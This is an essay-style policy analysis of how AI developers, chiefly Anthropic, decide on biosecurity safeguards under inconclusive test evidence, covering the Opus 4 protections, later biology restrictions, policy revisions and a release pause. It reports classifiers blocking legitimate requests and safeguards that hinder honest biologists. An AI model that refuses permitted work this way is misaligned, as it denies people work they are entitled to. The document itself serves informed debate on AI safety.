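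Forecasts suggest how large that disputed area is. In the later biosecurity survey, a quarter of forecasters put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If an epidemic would do $1 trillion in damage and a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk, the safeguard would be worth at most $5 million a year to the least worried quarter and at least $1 billion a year to the most worried quarter. Most forecasters would easily choose a safeguard that cost $1 million. They would disagree sharply about one that cost $100 million, and the test results could not settle the disagreement.

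It is reasonable to consider marginal risk, because restricting one model achieves little if attackers can use another that is just as good. But if five companies each release a similar model, each can truthfully say that its own adds almost no risk, even if the five together have made an attack much easier. A requirement to show marginal risk therefore works better for judging one company's decision than whether the industry needs rules.

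### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic faced this choice when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time called for a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below that threshold not to need these protections, but it had improved on some related tests. Anthropic therefore decided in advance to apply them to its next top model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

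Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested. Anthropic still had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule that out.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read prompts and replies as they appear and block a narrow range of harmful biological content. Anthropic also offered rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks and tightened security to stop outsiders from stealing the model. It expected the classifiers to block legitimate requests by mistake in a small share of traffic and to raise computing costs moderately. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that the model didn't need them.

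Weak evidence was enough for this decision because the measures were narrow, fairly cheap and reversible. Even someone who wants proof before the government imposes costly restrictions could accept these measures, particularly because the company imposed them on itself. Other companies reasoned similarly. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

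The same reasoning has since led to broader restrictions. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current ones. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict many biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company also disrupted scientists' research as a precaution, because it couldn't tell whether their purpose was legitimate. These measures hinder honest biologists more than the 2025 filters did, so the demand for better evidence is a stronger objection to them.

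### What company rules require now

Anthropic came to see inconclusive tests as a problem for its whole policy. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports the company's explanation that its biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, which made the thresholds hard to use as red lines. Anthropic (2026) wrote that confirming a model was below its threshold for automating AI research had also become harder and more subjective than it would like. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to stop training automatically if adequate safeguards weren't ready.

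Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out what the company now promises to do:

- It will keep protections at least as strong as those of May 2025 for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- It will extend them to more uses for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.
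- It will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering test results, safeguards, the risk that remains and whether the benefits justify it.
- If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the report.

The policy also recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known kinds of weapons but does not guarantee it. The recommendation puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't define "strong". If it meant high certainty in GRADE's sense, a developer would need conclusive evidence that at least one link in the chain was broken. OpenAI's rules also tie safeguards to capability levels.

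Anthropic has recently taken more expensive precautions. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety measures catch up (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay.

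Amodei (2026) announced these steps in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them. He also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and independent testing, and would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

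The testing requirements would produce evidence, which both sides of the dispute want. The thresholds are harder to justify, because a test result could delay the release of a model worth billions of dollars, and the evidence linking biology and cyber scores to harm is very weak. The safeguards condition makes the proposal less drastic than a ban, since a developer could still release the model by protecting it better. The law's cost would depend on whether developers can build good enough safeguards, and on who decides what is good enough.
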